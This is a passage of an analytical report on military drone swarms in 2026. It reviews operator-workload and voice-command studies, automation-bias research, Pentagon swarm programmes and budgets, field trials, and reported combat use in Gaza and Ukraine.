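- It had two commanders, both of whom helped develop the system. They had been on the project since 2017 and spent three to eight hours a week using the interface.
- Many of the robots were simulated. On the main days with a single commander, 81 to 93 real robots took part. The shift with the most, 140, had two commanders.
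- Other people swapped batteries, watched for safety problems and ran the computer that passed on orders. Another OFFSET team divided the work into five roles, and its commander didn't directly control the swarm at all, according to *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023).
- The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the algorithm used a typical value for visual workload. It couldn't detect a commander with too much to look at, which is probably the likeliest overload in this job.

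Stress may have raised some scores, because it increases heart rate and breathing rate. The algorithm sometimes detected heavy physical work when the commander was hardly moving.

Even so, the study is good evidence that a highly trained person can launch and redirect a large group of drones for hours in difficult conditions. It can't show how many soldiers could learn to do this.

### Spoken commands

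Many researchers have recently tried to replace menus and hand controllers with speech, which is also the aim of a Pentagon contest called Orchestrator. Ameri, Giacomossi and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Voice Command for Multi-UAV Swarms Using Small Language Models*, tested a system in which a speech recogniser transcribes the order and a small language model turns it into an action and a target. The model could choose from 13 actions, such as "inspect" or "land", and nine targets, such as "drone two" or "team red".

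Speech recognisers often confuse words that sound alike. This one wrote "drone too" for "drone two", and "Sophie" for "show feed". Ameri and colleagues therefore told the language model to look for such mistakes and correct them from context. They tried the system 10,000 times, using synthetic voices with 11 accents:

| Audio | Correction | Right action | Right drone or team | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
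| Clean | No | 85% | 57% | 51% |
| Clean | Yes | 92% | 75% | 70% |
| Noisy | No | 76% | 51% | 42% |
| Noisy | Yes | 85% | 70% | 63% |

Even with correction and clean audio, three commands in ten went wrong. The researchers introduced some of these errors deliberately, to imitate tired operators and bad transcription. They left the drone's name out of 15% of commands and turned 5% of harmless commands into critical ones, such as "abort". Some of the synthetic speech was also hard for people to understand. These results come from a stress test, so a trained operator with a good microphone might do much better.

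The rate of wrongly executed critical commands is more worrying. With correction, it was 7.4% in clean audio and 15.3% in noise, against a design goal of zero. In the full design, the operator confirms critical commands, but the test had no human operators who could reject the wrong ones.

Repeating orders also reduces fan-out. If 63% of attempts succeed and the operator notices every failure, an order takes 1.6 attempts on average. The 10-second interaction then takes 16 seconds, and the fan-out falls from 7 to less than 5. An accent that the system handles badly would make this worse, because repeating the same words may produce the same mistake.

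In *CommandSwarm* (Majeed and Majid, 2026), a language model wrote whole plans for a simulated swarm, and a checking program rejected any plan with the wrong structure or an action outside a fixed list. After extra training, the model produced acceptable plans for 72% of 50 test commands, or 98% when each command came with two worked examples. The checker may still pass a plan that does the wrong thing, such as sending the drones south when the operator asked for a search of the north field. Turning speech into English text took about 4 seconds, during which a drone at 10 m/s flies 40 m, so an emergency stop needs a button rather than a spoken command.

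*Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (2026) points out that language models can give different outputs for identical inputs, so the same words may not produce the same behaviour twice. This makes it hard for operators to learn from experience what an order will do. Tests with people lag behind the software. *SwarmChat* (2025) leaves large user studies for later, and *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026) also postpones a study of workload and whether users notice errors.

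### Judging targets

In the OFFSET exercises, the commander steered the drones but never had to decide whether a blurred shape was a soldier or a farmer. Printed square markers, similar to QR codes, represented civilians, enemies and bombs. A drone's camera read each marker and software looked up its meaning. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that a less reliable way of recognising objects could increase the commander's workload. In earlier exercises, live video had been of little use outdoors because the images were poor and the radio links limited.

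Grouping drones doesn't save the operator time when a person must approve each attack, because each possible target needs its own decision and a larger swarm usually finds more targets. If 20 possible targets appear within two minutes, the operator has six seconds for each. If a proper check takes 10 seconds, the operator will have checked 12 by the end of the two minutes, and eight will still be waiting. The operator must then delay those eight attacks, let the targets go or approve the attacks without checking.

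People under such pressure may show automation bias, accepting a machine's suggestion without checking it. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) measured this in *What is Human in Judgment?* with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then usually received a suggestion, supposedly from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers made some suggestions wrong on purpose.

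Members of the public switched to a wrong answer suggested by the algorithm in 9% of the 1,592 easier trials analysed, even though they could have checked it against a guide. Across all kinds of advice, cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the public. They were also more selective, switching in 8.5% of cases when told that the adviser had been tested extensively and in 4.6% when told that testing was still under way. For the public, the two rates were almost the same.

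Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the difference. A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at the task, so they had less reason to change their minds. They got 77% of the practice questions right, while the public got 52%, which is barely better than guessing.

*Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021) found a stronger effect in an experiment with small drones. Online participants understood 62.5% of the mission's status correctly when a drone had made the right decision, but only 23% when it had made a wrong one. Five experts also accepted a drone's false report that a person was in the scene. Some designers hope that explanations will help people catch mistakes, but the drones' explanations of their decisions made the bias worse.

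Better software doesn't eliminate overreliance on automation. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which people made more errors of this kind with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. Distrusting a correct system can also be deadly, as when the crew of the USS Vincennes rejected their combat system's identification of Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner in 1988 and shot the plane down.

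Long watches create the opposite problem from the six-second rush. An operator with little to do may lose track of what the robots are doing and react badly when something happens, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. The OFFSET study provides little evidence about it, because the algorithm never registered too low a workload for the commanders. Their shifts lasted at most three and a half hours, though on 16 November the commander's own fatigue rating still rose from 18 to 67 out of 100 in two hours. In *From One to Many* (2024), people also found a task harder when more robots were active, particularly in longer sessions. None of these studies tested how an operator responds when one real target appears after hours of quiet, as could happen with a swarm that watches an area for days.

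Measuring workload also doesn't show whether the approvals were right. Suppose three of the 20 possible targets are civilian vehicles. An operator who approves everything does very little work and makes three fatal mistakes. That operator would still look better on chest-strap readings than one who studies every picture, who may go into overload but make none of those mistakes.

To measure judgement, researchers would have to hide known false targets among real ones and count wrong approvals and wrong refusals. Kahn and colleagues did this with single aircraft on a screen, but a test for swarms would need many drones reporting at once and an operator who also has to steer them. It would also need hundreds of false targets, because a short run without a mistake proves little, as with the forced collisions in Phillips and colleagues' flights.

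## Military plans and trials: what has been ordered and what has been shown

In 2026 the US military ordered tens of thousands of small attack drones for soldiers to fly one at a time. The largest swarm it showed in public that year had 18 drones, counting only swarms whose size was published. The Army did not say whether those 18 drones coordinated with one another.

### Perdix and OFFSET

The US military had flown a bigger swarm ten years earlier. In October 2016, three F/A-18 fighters released 103 small drones called Perdix over California. The Pentagon reported that the drones made decisions together, flew in formation and adapted when members joined or dropped out. Each weighed 290 g and could fly for a little over 20 minutes. Because the jets carried them to the area, the drones could spend nearly all of that time on their task.

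DARPA's OFFSET programme then aimed to have up to 250 air and ground robots work together in a city. DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021) describes six increasingly difficult field experiments, meant to prepare for small infantry units commanding such groups. In the last experiment, the team whose workload Adams and colleagues measured used 140 robots in its largest shift.

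### The Orchestrator contest

Drones from different manufacturers often come with different control software, so a soldier can't easily command them as one group. The Pentagon is trying to solve this with a contest called the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, with awards of up to $100 million. The Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, announced the contest on 13 January in *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026). Its partners in the contest are the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which the Pentagon set up in 2025 to speed up its work on uncrewed systems.

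The commander gives an order by voice, text or touch, and the software turns it into instructions for each vehicle. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who led the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group at the time, wanted commanders to describe the effects, limits, timing and priorities in plain language instead of clicking through menus.

Suppose a commander says, "Watch both ends of the bridge until dark, and keep the boats out of sight." The software must identify the drones with suitable cameras, assign each a position, translate its task into commands that its manufacturer's autopilot accepts, and move the boats. It must also show the commander how it interpreted the order, because an error in interpretation affects every vehicle. In Ameri and colleagues' deliberately difficult test of spoken commands, a system that corrected its own transcripts still got the action or the drone wrong in at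 least three out of ten attempts.

Companies had until 25 January to apply to the contest, and none could join after the first round, or "sprint". The problems get harder with each sprint, and companies that can't solve them drop out. Those that succeed can move straight to contracts for larger-scale use.

A Reuters report carried by The News described the contest as lasting six months, but it was still running after ten. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reprints a 19 November statement in which the Pentagon promised to publish the results when the contest ends. According to ExecutiveGov, evaluators tested the entries live and considered whether they reduced the operator's workload and worked with different vehicles. The Pentagon has not yet published how many vehicles an operator commanded or how often the software misinterpreted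 an order.

Most of what is known about the companies comes from unnamed sources. Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Compete in Pentagon Contest for Autonomous Drone Tech* (2026) reports that SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI are competing, which Reuters could not confirm. OpenAI has a narrower role as a partner of two defence companies in the contest. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) reports that OpenAI's technology would only turn spoken commands into digital instructions, and would not fly the drones, connect to weapons or choose targets. Even with these limits, a program that mistakes "team red" for "team green" would send the wrong drones.

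Google submitted a successful proposal but withdrew on 11 February after an internal ethics review, according to records described in Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026). Anthropic also submitted a proposal while it was arguing with the Pentagon about limits on the military use of its technology, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026) reports.

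The launch announcement sets no minimum flight time, which is reasonable for software that has to work with any vehicle. Keeping ten quadcopters on station takes hundreds of flights a day, and the software could take over calling in replacements and sending home drones that are low on battery. A contest could test that without requiring any drone to fly longer.

### Swarm Forge

The Pentagon's second swarm project, Swarm Forge, tests complete groups of drones in the field. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon preparing for drone swarm ‘crucible’* describes the call for proposals, in which the Pentagon's AI office admitted that the United States "currently lacks the inventory and the doctrine" for massed, coordinated robots. The office plans to hold a test event, called a Crucible, every three months. It wants to give military units a working package of drones, software and tactics within 90 days.

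The requirements match this report's definition of a swarm more closely than those of any other US programme described here. Drones from several makers must divide roles among themselves. Control must be decentralised, so that the loss of one drone doesn't stop the group, and the drones must navigate and communicate despite jamming. The office wants the drones to operate with as little operator intervention as possible, but under "meaningful human command". It doesn't explain what an operator must be able to do for command to be meaningful.

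That question could become harder because the office wants operators to be able to change, during a mission, how confident the software must be before it labels something a target. If an operator lowers the threshold from 90% to 70%, the drones will miss fewer tanks but also mistake more tractors for tanks. If the new setting goes to every drone, one person's hasty decision changes what the whole swarm treats as a target.

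The Crucible on 22–26 June required each swarm to have at least four drones operating at once. This minimum is low because, by the fan-out formula, one person may be able to supervise four drones without any swarm software. A trial with four drones therefore can't show that coordination saves many operators, though it can show that machines from different makers coordinate.

The office received 133 submissions and chose 25 companies, some to fly and others to watch, according to Jamison (2026) in *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative*. The event took place at Camp Blanding, a military base in Florida. Lockheed Martin (2026) says its software flew there and showed both attack and defence, but does not report how many drones flew, how long they flew or whether any failed. Teams from five countries competed in flying small drones at a separate "Drone Crucible"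 in Bavaria in November, according to Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian troops share battlefield drone expertise with 4 NATO allies*.

DefenseScoop's account of the Swarm Forge requirements includes no flight time either, so a company could presumably meet the four-drone minimum with a flight of a few minutes.

### Drone Dominance buys drones, not swarms

Most of the drones the Pentagon has ordered come through a third programme, Drone Dominance. Alaska Native News' *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway*, a reprint of a Pentagon release, describes a two-year, $1.1 billion effort to supply cheap one-way attack drones. The Pentagon hopes to have more than 200,000 by 2027 and to cut the price of each from $5,000 to about $3,000.

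Companies compete in rounds called Gauntlets, and the best receive orders. In the first, soldiers and marines had two hours of training on each system before they tried to hit targets 6.2 miles (10 km) away, according to SlashGear's *30,000 New Drones* (2026). The winner, Skycutter's Shrike 10 Fiber, unrolls up to 20 km of optical cable behind it. The cable carries the pilot's commands and the video, so there is no radio link to jam. This works very well for one pilot with one drone but poorly for a swarm, because each drone would need its own cable to the ground, and the cables could tangle when drones cross paths.

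The second Gauntlet, in August at Fort Carson, Colorado, included attacks from 15 km away, flights after dark and tests against jamming. ExecutiveGov's *Drone Dominance Program Selects Top 5 for 60,000-Drone Order* describes no test in which drones had to coordinate. Military Times reports that Neros, which came first in the close-quarters category, fits its Archer drone with software that flies it to a target the operator has selected. This automates the end of a single drone's flight and could be useful in a swarm, but it gives an Archer no information about what other Archers are doing.

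Sources disagree about how many drones the Pentagon ordered in the first round of its Drone Dominance Program. Tech Times' *Pentagon FPV Attack Drone Orders Hit 20,000, Trail 30,000 Target* (2026) counted 20,000 on the programme's public leaderboard in June, while the Pentagon gave the figure as 30,000 the same month. The leaderboard count was lower because the third-placed company had no contract yet. Harper's *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (2026) reports that the Pentagon planned to buy about 60,000 more after the second round. Neros is to supply 14,000 of these, and Perennial Autonomy, which won the long-distance category, is to supply 8,000.

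These tests set a distance instead of a flight time. A drone flying at 100 km/h covers 15 km in nine minutes and needs some extra time to search, so a drone that could never watch an area for an hour can still win an order. Shephard's *Pentagon’s bomber UAV trials test how fast industry can respond* (2026) reports that a later round, on 13 November in Michigan, tried reusable bomber drones for the first time. Reusable drones can at least be rotated, because they return for fresh batteries.

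### What the budget request would pay for

The Pentagon's 2027 budget request for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group covers more than swarms. DefenseScoop (2026) reports that the request is for as much as $54.6 billion, about 240 times the $225.9 million for 2026. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that $53.6 billion of this would cover "all unmanned efforts", including purchases, training and upkeep.

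Primary Ignition's *Pentagon Drone Production Funding Push Reaches $50B in New Reconciliation* (2026) gives the budget document's own division of that sum:

| Purpose | Amount requested | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Buying uncrewed systems and building up industry | $16.9 billion | 32% |
| Defence against uncrewed systems | $14.4 billion | 27% |
| Supplying troops under attack | $13.5 billion | 25% |
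| Collaborative autonomy | $4.5 billion | 8% |
| Personnel and institutions | $4.3 billion | 8% |

Collaborative autonomy is the budget heading that best fits swarm software, but its money may not all go to small drones, since large uncrewed aircraft and boats can also collaborate. Some of the purchasing money may also buy drones that could join a swarm later, so the 8% is only a rough guide to priorities.

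Congress also has to approve the money. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth asked in October for roughly $50 billion for autonomous systems through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority. Primary Ignition describes this request as separate from the $53.6 billion one. The two probably overlap, because Breaking Defense (2026) had reported in April that most of the group's money would come through reconciliation.

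MeriTalk's *Hegseth Ties Autonomous Warfare Plans to Uncertain Reconciliation Funding* (2026) reports that the House has allowed only $60 billion for all defence spending by that route, mostly for munitions and current conflicts. A headline accompanying Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* suggests that by December the effort appeared to have reached a dead end. The senators who write the regular defence budget want to spend more on drones, but in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, they argue for steady yearly increases and doubt that one-time funding will be enough.

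UA.News' *Pentagon incorporates DAWG into new autonomous warfare group* reports that a task force under US Special Operations Command is absorbing DAWG, in preparation for a separate Autonomous Warfare Command. The Pentagon wants that command to start work by October 2027, but support for it in Congress is uncertain.

The programmes can be compared by what they buy and what they require:

| Programme | What it buys | Must drones coordinate? | Endurance requirement |
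|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | Software for commanding a mixed fleet | Yes, through the software | None in the launch announcement |
| Swarm Forge | Swarms of at least four drones | Yes, among themselves | None reported |
| Drone Dominance | Attack drones, mostly for one-way flights | No | None reported; targets up to 15 km away |
| Defense Autonomous Warfare Group request | Uncrewed systems of many kinds, and defences against them | Only in part | None reported |

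### Three or four drones at Camp Blanding

The US military's first public test of a swarm with live explosives took place at Camp Blanding on 8 January 2026. According to DefenseScoop's *U.S. military says it conducted the first kinetic drone swarm* (2026), troops launched four FPV drones towards a column of inflatable tanks. One drone led the other three to their targets, which exploded almost together. An official said that a single operator had commanded three types of drone through a shared communication system. The official did not specify, when asked, whether or how the drones had used AI.

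Auterion (2026), the company whose software apparently controlled the drones, says that three drones struck three targets and gives the date as 13 January. The numbers agree if Auterion left out the leader. The date appears at the head of a press release published on 19 January, so it may be when the company wrote the announcement. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test* (2026) treats it as the date of the test. There may also have been two tests, since DefenseScoop mentions plastic explosives and Auterion describes warheads that fire a metal slug through armour.

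According to Auterion, the operator chose the objectives and authorised the strike, and the software handled navigation, spacing and the final approach. This requires fewer pilots, because three FPV drones normally need one pilot each.

Whether it was a swarm depends on what would have happened if a drone had failed. If the leader had crashed, another drone might have taken over, or the three followers might have been left without a destination. Neither account describes a test of this. Auterion calls the range a "contested, operationally realistic environment" but doesn't mention a jammer, and neither account gives a flight time.

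A month earlier, on 11 December 2025, Auterion had shown a larger group near Munich. SOFREP's *Auterion’s Drone Swarm Demo Shows How Future Wars Will Be Fought* describes eight FPV drones and two winged ones, from three manufacturers. The audience was government customers, according to McNabb (2025) in *Auterion Demonstrates First Multi-Manufacturer Combat Drone Swarm*. Both articles rely on the company's account, and Auterion had an obvious reason to choose conditions in which its software would do well.

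### Six drones in the rain on Salisbury Plain

In a surveillance trial in southern England, soldiers from Australia, Britain and the United States, the partners in the AUKUS agreement on military technology, flew up to six drones at a time. An operator assigned an area and a type of mission. The software divided the area among the drones, which scanned it and sent pictures back to the operator's device. The Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners test drone swarm tactics* (2026) quotes a soldier who calls the software "pretty simple".

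Simple software may be enough for this task. The six drones may work as a real swarm, redrawing the boundaries of their search areas when one fails, or they may search separately after the software divides the area once. It is unclear from the Australian account which they do.

The conditions were more realistic than in most research flights because it rained almost continuously and the drones looked for targets in woodland, where trees hide shapes and change the light. In the OFFSET exercises, the drones had read printed markers. The soldiers repeatedly checked what the software had identified, and engineers used the results to retrain it in the field. Neither government has published what would be the most useful number, how often the software was right before or after the retraining.

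According to the British Army's *Strength in swarms* (2026), the three-week experiment began with two weeks of preparation and planning, and the three countries took turns flying missions in the final week. For the British Army, the main achievement was that intelligence from one country's drones reached the other two countries' computers almost immediately. Such a network for sharing results would be just as useful with drones that never exchange messages in flight.

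Earlier trials in the series used two drones, so using six was progress. The organisers plan to add simulated drones next year to reach the numbers they would expect in combat. Simulated drones are a cheap way to test whether an operator can cope with that many, but they don't reproduce interference between radios or the effect of cold on batteries unless someone programs these in.

### Britain's eight drones and China's Atlas

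Britain is also developing swarms. On 28 April 2026, a group of companies led by Applied Intuition UK flew eight quadcopters in Wales, as Janes' *Applied Intuition UK progresses UAV swarming effort to boost British combat mass* (2026) reports from the scene. Operators directed the mission from a shipping container, which in the scenario was 80 km behind the front. The larger winged drones that would have covered the long distances did not fly.

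Each of the eight quadcopters had its own pilot standing by. The company said this was a safety rule for the day, which is sensible when software under development flies drones above people. But the event therefore used at least one person per drone, the ratio it was supposed to improve on. Judging the software would require knowing how often the pilots took over.

The company's land systems lead told Janes that there should be no limit to the number of drones in a swarm. That claim is hard to accept for drones that must all send data across the group, given Gupta and Kumar's result on radio capacity. The claim is more plausible for drones that communicate only with their neighbours, though they still need enough room in the air to avoid collisions.

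China has shown a truck-launched drone swarm system called Atlas. Chinese state media say one truck can carry 48 fixed-wing drones and one command vehicle can control 96. Chinese companies already fly thousands of drones in light shows, so putting 96 in the air is relatively easy. These capacity claims are little evidence of how well that many drones work together, and no evidence of how they would cope with losses or jamming.

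### A defensive swarm that lost two members

In September 2026, Lockheed Martin described a trial at T-REX, a US military technology event. This trial came closer than the others to testing whether a group of drones adapts. A radar detected a group of "hostile" drones, and a truck launched defending drones to form a three-dimensional barrier in front of the attackers. When the attackers turned or split up, software recalculated the defenders' positions. One operator managed the defenders and could order individual drones to home in on attackers.

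Two defending drones temporarily lost their connection, and the company says that the barrier "remained effective". A swarm should be able to adjust to such a loss, unlike light-show drones flying preset routes. But it's unclear whether the other drones closed the gap or the two drones simply held their last positions until the connection came back. The company doesn't give the size of the group, and losing two drones from a barrier of six would be a much harder test than losing two from 30. It also doesn't explain why the connections failed, so the incident isn't evidence of resistance to jamming.

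Lockheed Martin reports that the defenders locked on to the attackers, which it describes as "establishing the ability" to intercept them. It doesn't report that any defender hit an attacker.

### Eighteen drones at Grafenwoehr

The year's largest demonstration took place on 12 November at Grafenwoehr, a US training area in Germany. A robotic vehicle called R3NEGADE drove out of a shipping container about 6 m long and launched 18 drones, which attacked a target with explosives. The drones flew without a soldier alongside to operate them, according to TV Azteca's *Drones kamikaze* (2026), which cites the US Army. Soldiers flew one FPV drone by hand in a separate attack.

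The Army called the attack coordinated and autonomous, and *US Army tests drone swarms and armed ground vehicles in Germany* (Singsit, 2026) also describes coordinated strikes. But the Ukrainian technology site GSMinfo points out that the Army did not explain how the system worked. The drones may have divided up tasks in flight, or each may have followed a plan loaded beforehand. GSMinfo also notes the lack of information about jamming and moving targets.

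Portal Obronny's *Wyrzutnia roju dronów na bezzałogowej platormie. U.S. Army zaprezentowała R3NEGADE* reports that the vehicle launched the drones one after another. If one drone left every three seconds, the last would take off 51 seconds after the first, which would already be 1.4 km away at 100 km/h. If the drones flew straight to the target, they would arrive in a long line, and a defender could shoot at them one by one. To arrive together, the early ones would have to circle or take a longer route. The drones could coordinate this by exchanging messages, but a planner could also calculate the routes before launch, so a simultaneous arrival wouldn't prove that the drones had communicated.

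The trials compare as follows. "Not given" means that the named sources don't report it:

| Trial | Reported by | Drones | What people did | Jamming | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munich, December 2025 | SOFREP, McNabb, from the company | 10 | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Camp Blanding, January 2026 | DefenseScoop, Auterion | 3 or 4 | One operator chose targets and authorised the strike | "Contested" range, no details | Not given |
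| Wales, April 2026 | Janes | 8 | Operators directed the mission; one safety pilot per drone | Not given | Not given |
| June Crucible, 2026 | DefenseScoop, Jamison | At least 4 per swarm required | Few interventions wanted | Resistance required, results not given | 5-day event |
| Salisbury Plain, 2026 | Australian Department of Defence, British Army | Up to 6 | Assigned areas and checked what the software found | Not given | Flights in 1 week of 3 |
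| T-REX, reported September 2026 | Lockheed Martin | Not given | One operator managed the group | Two lost connections, cause not given | Not given |
| Grafenwoehr, November 2026 | TV Azteca, GSMinfo | 18 | No operator alongside; other roles not given | Not given | Not given |

### Launching late instead of flying long

The plans can work without long flights partly because a drone waiting on the ground uses hardly any energy. Suppose a commander wants 18 armed drones ready to strike a place 10 km away at any time of day. If they wait in the air and each can fly for 30 minutes, the unit needs at least 864 flights a day, even without counting the trips there and back. Drones kept in a container need no flights until the order comes, and at 100 km/h they arrive six minutes after launch.

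A truck driving at 50 km/h can travel 5 km in those six minutes, so the drones must search for it when they arrive, or something else must track it. A container works best against targets that do not move, such as the parked bombers that Ukraine attacked in Operation Spiderweb. The Bulgarian news site Dir.bg compares the container at Grafenwoehr with that operation.

Someone also has to bring the container within range before launch. A drone that flies for 15 minutes at 100 km/h can cover 25 km, so the container must be closer to the target than that if the drone needs time to search. An army can easily do this by truck or train on its own side of the front line, but behind enemy lines it takes a secret operation. The drones may then sit for weeks in heat or frost with nobody to charge a weak battery or replace a damaged propeller. If the enemy finds the container before launch, all 18 drones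 are lost at once.

A carrier aircraft can take small drones most of the way to the target and release them in the air, as the fighters did with Perdix, so nothing has to be hidden nearby. A Perdix released over the target has nearly all of its 20 minutes of flight left for the task. If it were launched from the ground 15 km away, it would spend nearly ten of those minutes getting there at 50 knots (93 km/h).

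The US Army tested a newer carrier, Modalic's Autonomous Swarm Mothership, at Fort Bragg in September 2026, and it released smaller drones in flight, according to GSMinfo. If such an aircraft carries the drones while waiting near the target, the length of the wait depends on its endurance rather than the drones'. It is bigger and easier to detect than the drones, so air defences may force it to release them from much farther away.

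Neither method makes it cheap to watch an area all day. A drone can't film the area from inside a closed container, and drones released from the air usually don't come back. Keeping ten drones overhead for 24 hours would use up 720 of them if each flies for 20 minutes. If each weighed as much as a Perdix, they would total about 210 kg, which an aircraft could carry. At $5,000 each, the price the Pentagon expects to pay for an attack drone, they would cost $3.6 million a day.

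Containers can help with surveillance if the drones recharge in them, because shorter trips leave more time on station. But for continuous watch over its own positions, the U.S. Army (2026) lists a simpler tool, a small tethered drone, in its plans for autonomous systems.

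## Reports from combat: how much swarming has happened in war

The drone swarms used in war so far have been small. Ukrainian units usually fly three coordinating drones at a time, and Israel flew an undisclosed but apparently small number over Gaza in 2021. Almost all the evidence comes from the armies and companies involved, and little of it shows what information the drones exchanged.

### Gaza, May 2021

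Several accounts call Israel's use of drones against Hamas in May 2021 the first use of a drone swarm in combat. The trade site Defense Update reports that the drones were flown by a paratroop company that had previously fired mortars. The army had re-equipped the unit with drones from the Israeli arms maker Elbit Systems and a command system that compared the drones' pictures with existing intelligence. The unit flew more than 30 missions and found dozens of targets several kilometres beyond the border.

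Sources disagree about what hit those targets. Defense Update reports that the swarms found targets, struck them and checked the damage, all within minutes. According to UAS Vision, which relays The Times of Israel, each quadcopter watched one patch of land, and other aircraft or ground units fired when it detected a rocket or mortar launch. Defense One's *Israel’s Drone Swarm Over Gaza Should Worry Everyone* (2021) also describes mortars and ground-based missiles working with the drones, and finds no indication that the swarm chose whom to kill. The accounts may describe different missions, since Defense Update says some of the company's drones were armed.

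None of these accounts reports whether neighbouring drones took over an area when the drone covering it crashed or left to recharge, as they would in a swarm. The Modern War Institute at West Point concedes that little is known about the event, yet states that the drones made collective decisions. The Straits Times notes that it is unclear how they communicated. Part of the story comes from an interview that a company commander gave to the Israeli news site Walla. TurDef's *Israel Uses AI-Controlled Drone Swarms in Combat* identifies the commander only as Major M.

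The drones may have had better endurance than most quadcopters. One of the models Defense Update describes, Elbit's Thor, is listed with a flight time of 75 minutes, a top speed of 40 km/h and a radius of 10 km. At top speed, a Thor would take 15 minutes each way to fly the full radius, leaving 45 minutes on station. At 3 km, it would have 66 minutes. These times rely on catalogue figures, and the army has not published how long it kept any part of Gaza under watch.

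### A Swarmer mission, step by step

Much more is known about Swarmer, the Ukrainian company whose co-founder, Serhii Kupriienko, defines a swarm so narrowly. In September 2025 The Wall Street Journal interviewed him and a Ukrainian officer who used the software. Cherevko (2025), in *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets*, summarises the article, and Slashdot's *AI-Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield* reproduces part of its text. A common mission against a trench goes like this:

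1. The operator marks an area to search and orders the drones to attack when they find the enemy position.
2. A reconnaissance drone flies to the area, finds the trench and maps a route to it.
3. Two large quadcopters follow the route. Drones of this type can drop 25 small bombs or grenades along a trench.
4. The drones work out which of them will release its bombs, and when.
5. If one runs low on battery or stops working, the others change roles.

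The last step makes this a swarm, because the drones respond to a loss without waiting for a person. If the Russians shoot down one bomber, the other can take its turn, but a group of three has no spare scout. If the scout is shot down before it finds the trench, the bombers can continue only if their own cameras and software can do its job, which neither account describes.

The officer said the mission needs three people (a planner, a navigator and an operator) instead of the usual nine. That cuts the crew by two thirds but still leaves one person for every drone. The reduction would be larger if the same three people could fly eight drones, the most that any unit had used in combat, but the officer didn't say how many people a group that size needs.

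Ukrainian forces first used the software to lay mines, about a year before the article appeared. Minelaying was a sensible first use because a person can choose the location of every mine in advance and the drones don't have to recognise anything.

### From 100 uses to 100,000 missions

Swarmer's numbers are easy to mix up because they count different things:

| Number | What it counts | Who gave it |
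|---|---|---|
| 3 | Drones in a typical mission | Ukrainian officer, September 2025 |
| 8 | Most drones that other units had used at once | Same officer |
| 25 | Most drones in a test | Kupriienko, September 2025 |
| 690 | Drones that can connect to the system | Developers, February 2025 |
| Over 100 | Times one unit had used the software | Same officer |
| Over 70,000 | "Operations" by Ukrainian users | Kupriienko, September 2025 |
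| Over 100,000 | "Combat missions" since April 2024 | Swarmer, 2026 |

Kupriienko gave Defense One the figure of 70,000 operations for *This Ukrainian startup has re-invented drone swarming*, published in the same month as the Wall Street Journal article. If all of those operations were swarm attacks and the officer's unit was typical, about 700 units would have been using the software. That would be very widespread use, but in 2026 Ukrainian officials were still describing such projects as small.

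The later figure comes from a Swarmer press release that doesn't define a combat mission. It averages about 140 missions a day for two years. According to the release, most of Swarmer's customers are drone manufacturers that license the software and build it into their aircraft. The company may therefore be counting every flight by a drone that carries its software, including single-drone, minelaying and reconnaissance flights. That would make 100,000 missions plausible. The figure is good evidence that the software flies drones in a war, but not that the drones usually coordinate, and the number of swarm attacks would still be unknown.

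Kryzhanivska reports that Kupriienko has also said one swarm can include up to 690 drones. In an earlier article, Kryzhanivska gave 690 as the limit on simultaneous connections to the system, which the company could raise if necessary. This limit is a software setting, and nobody has reported a flight close to that size. In spring 2026, Swarmer was still working to bring groups of ten or more FPV drones into operational use.

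### Who decides to strike

Cherevko reports that a person marked the area and ordered the attack, and the drones then determined when to strike. The article's headline, which describes swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets, implies more autonomy than this.

How much control the operator has depends on when they order the attack, and the press reports are ambiguous about the timing. The operator may wait until the scout finds a trench and look at the picture before ordering the attack, which puts a human in the loop. Or the operator may give the order at the start, so that the drones attack as soon as the software recognises something as a trench. In that case, the operator might never see the target.

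More likely, the operator sees the target first. Kupriienko had told dev.ua that the software did not use automatic target recognition, and Kryzhanivska reported in September 2025 that the developers left the operator to decide whether to strike. According to The Straits Times, the operator uses the scout to find the target, and the bombers then attack it automatically.

Swarmer's US chief executive, Alex Fink, gave a clearer account to the news agency AFP in May 2026, published in Kyiv Post's *Sci-Fi or Battlefield Reality?*. He said that with the software, drones can fly to an area by themselves before pilots take over and attack by hand, or operators can select the targets and leave the attack to the drones. Fink said the technology was not ready to decide "what's a valid target", and that the company wanted people to make that decision.

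If pilots take over for the attack, the army loses much of the saving in people when it needs it most. Three drones can fly to a trench with one operator, but to attack together, each needs its own pilot for the last minute or two. If the drones attack on their own, one operator is enough, but may be unable to correct a mistake once the attack has begun.

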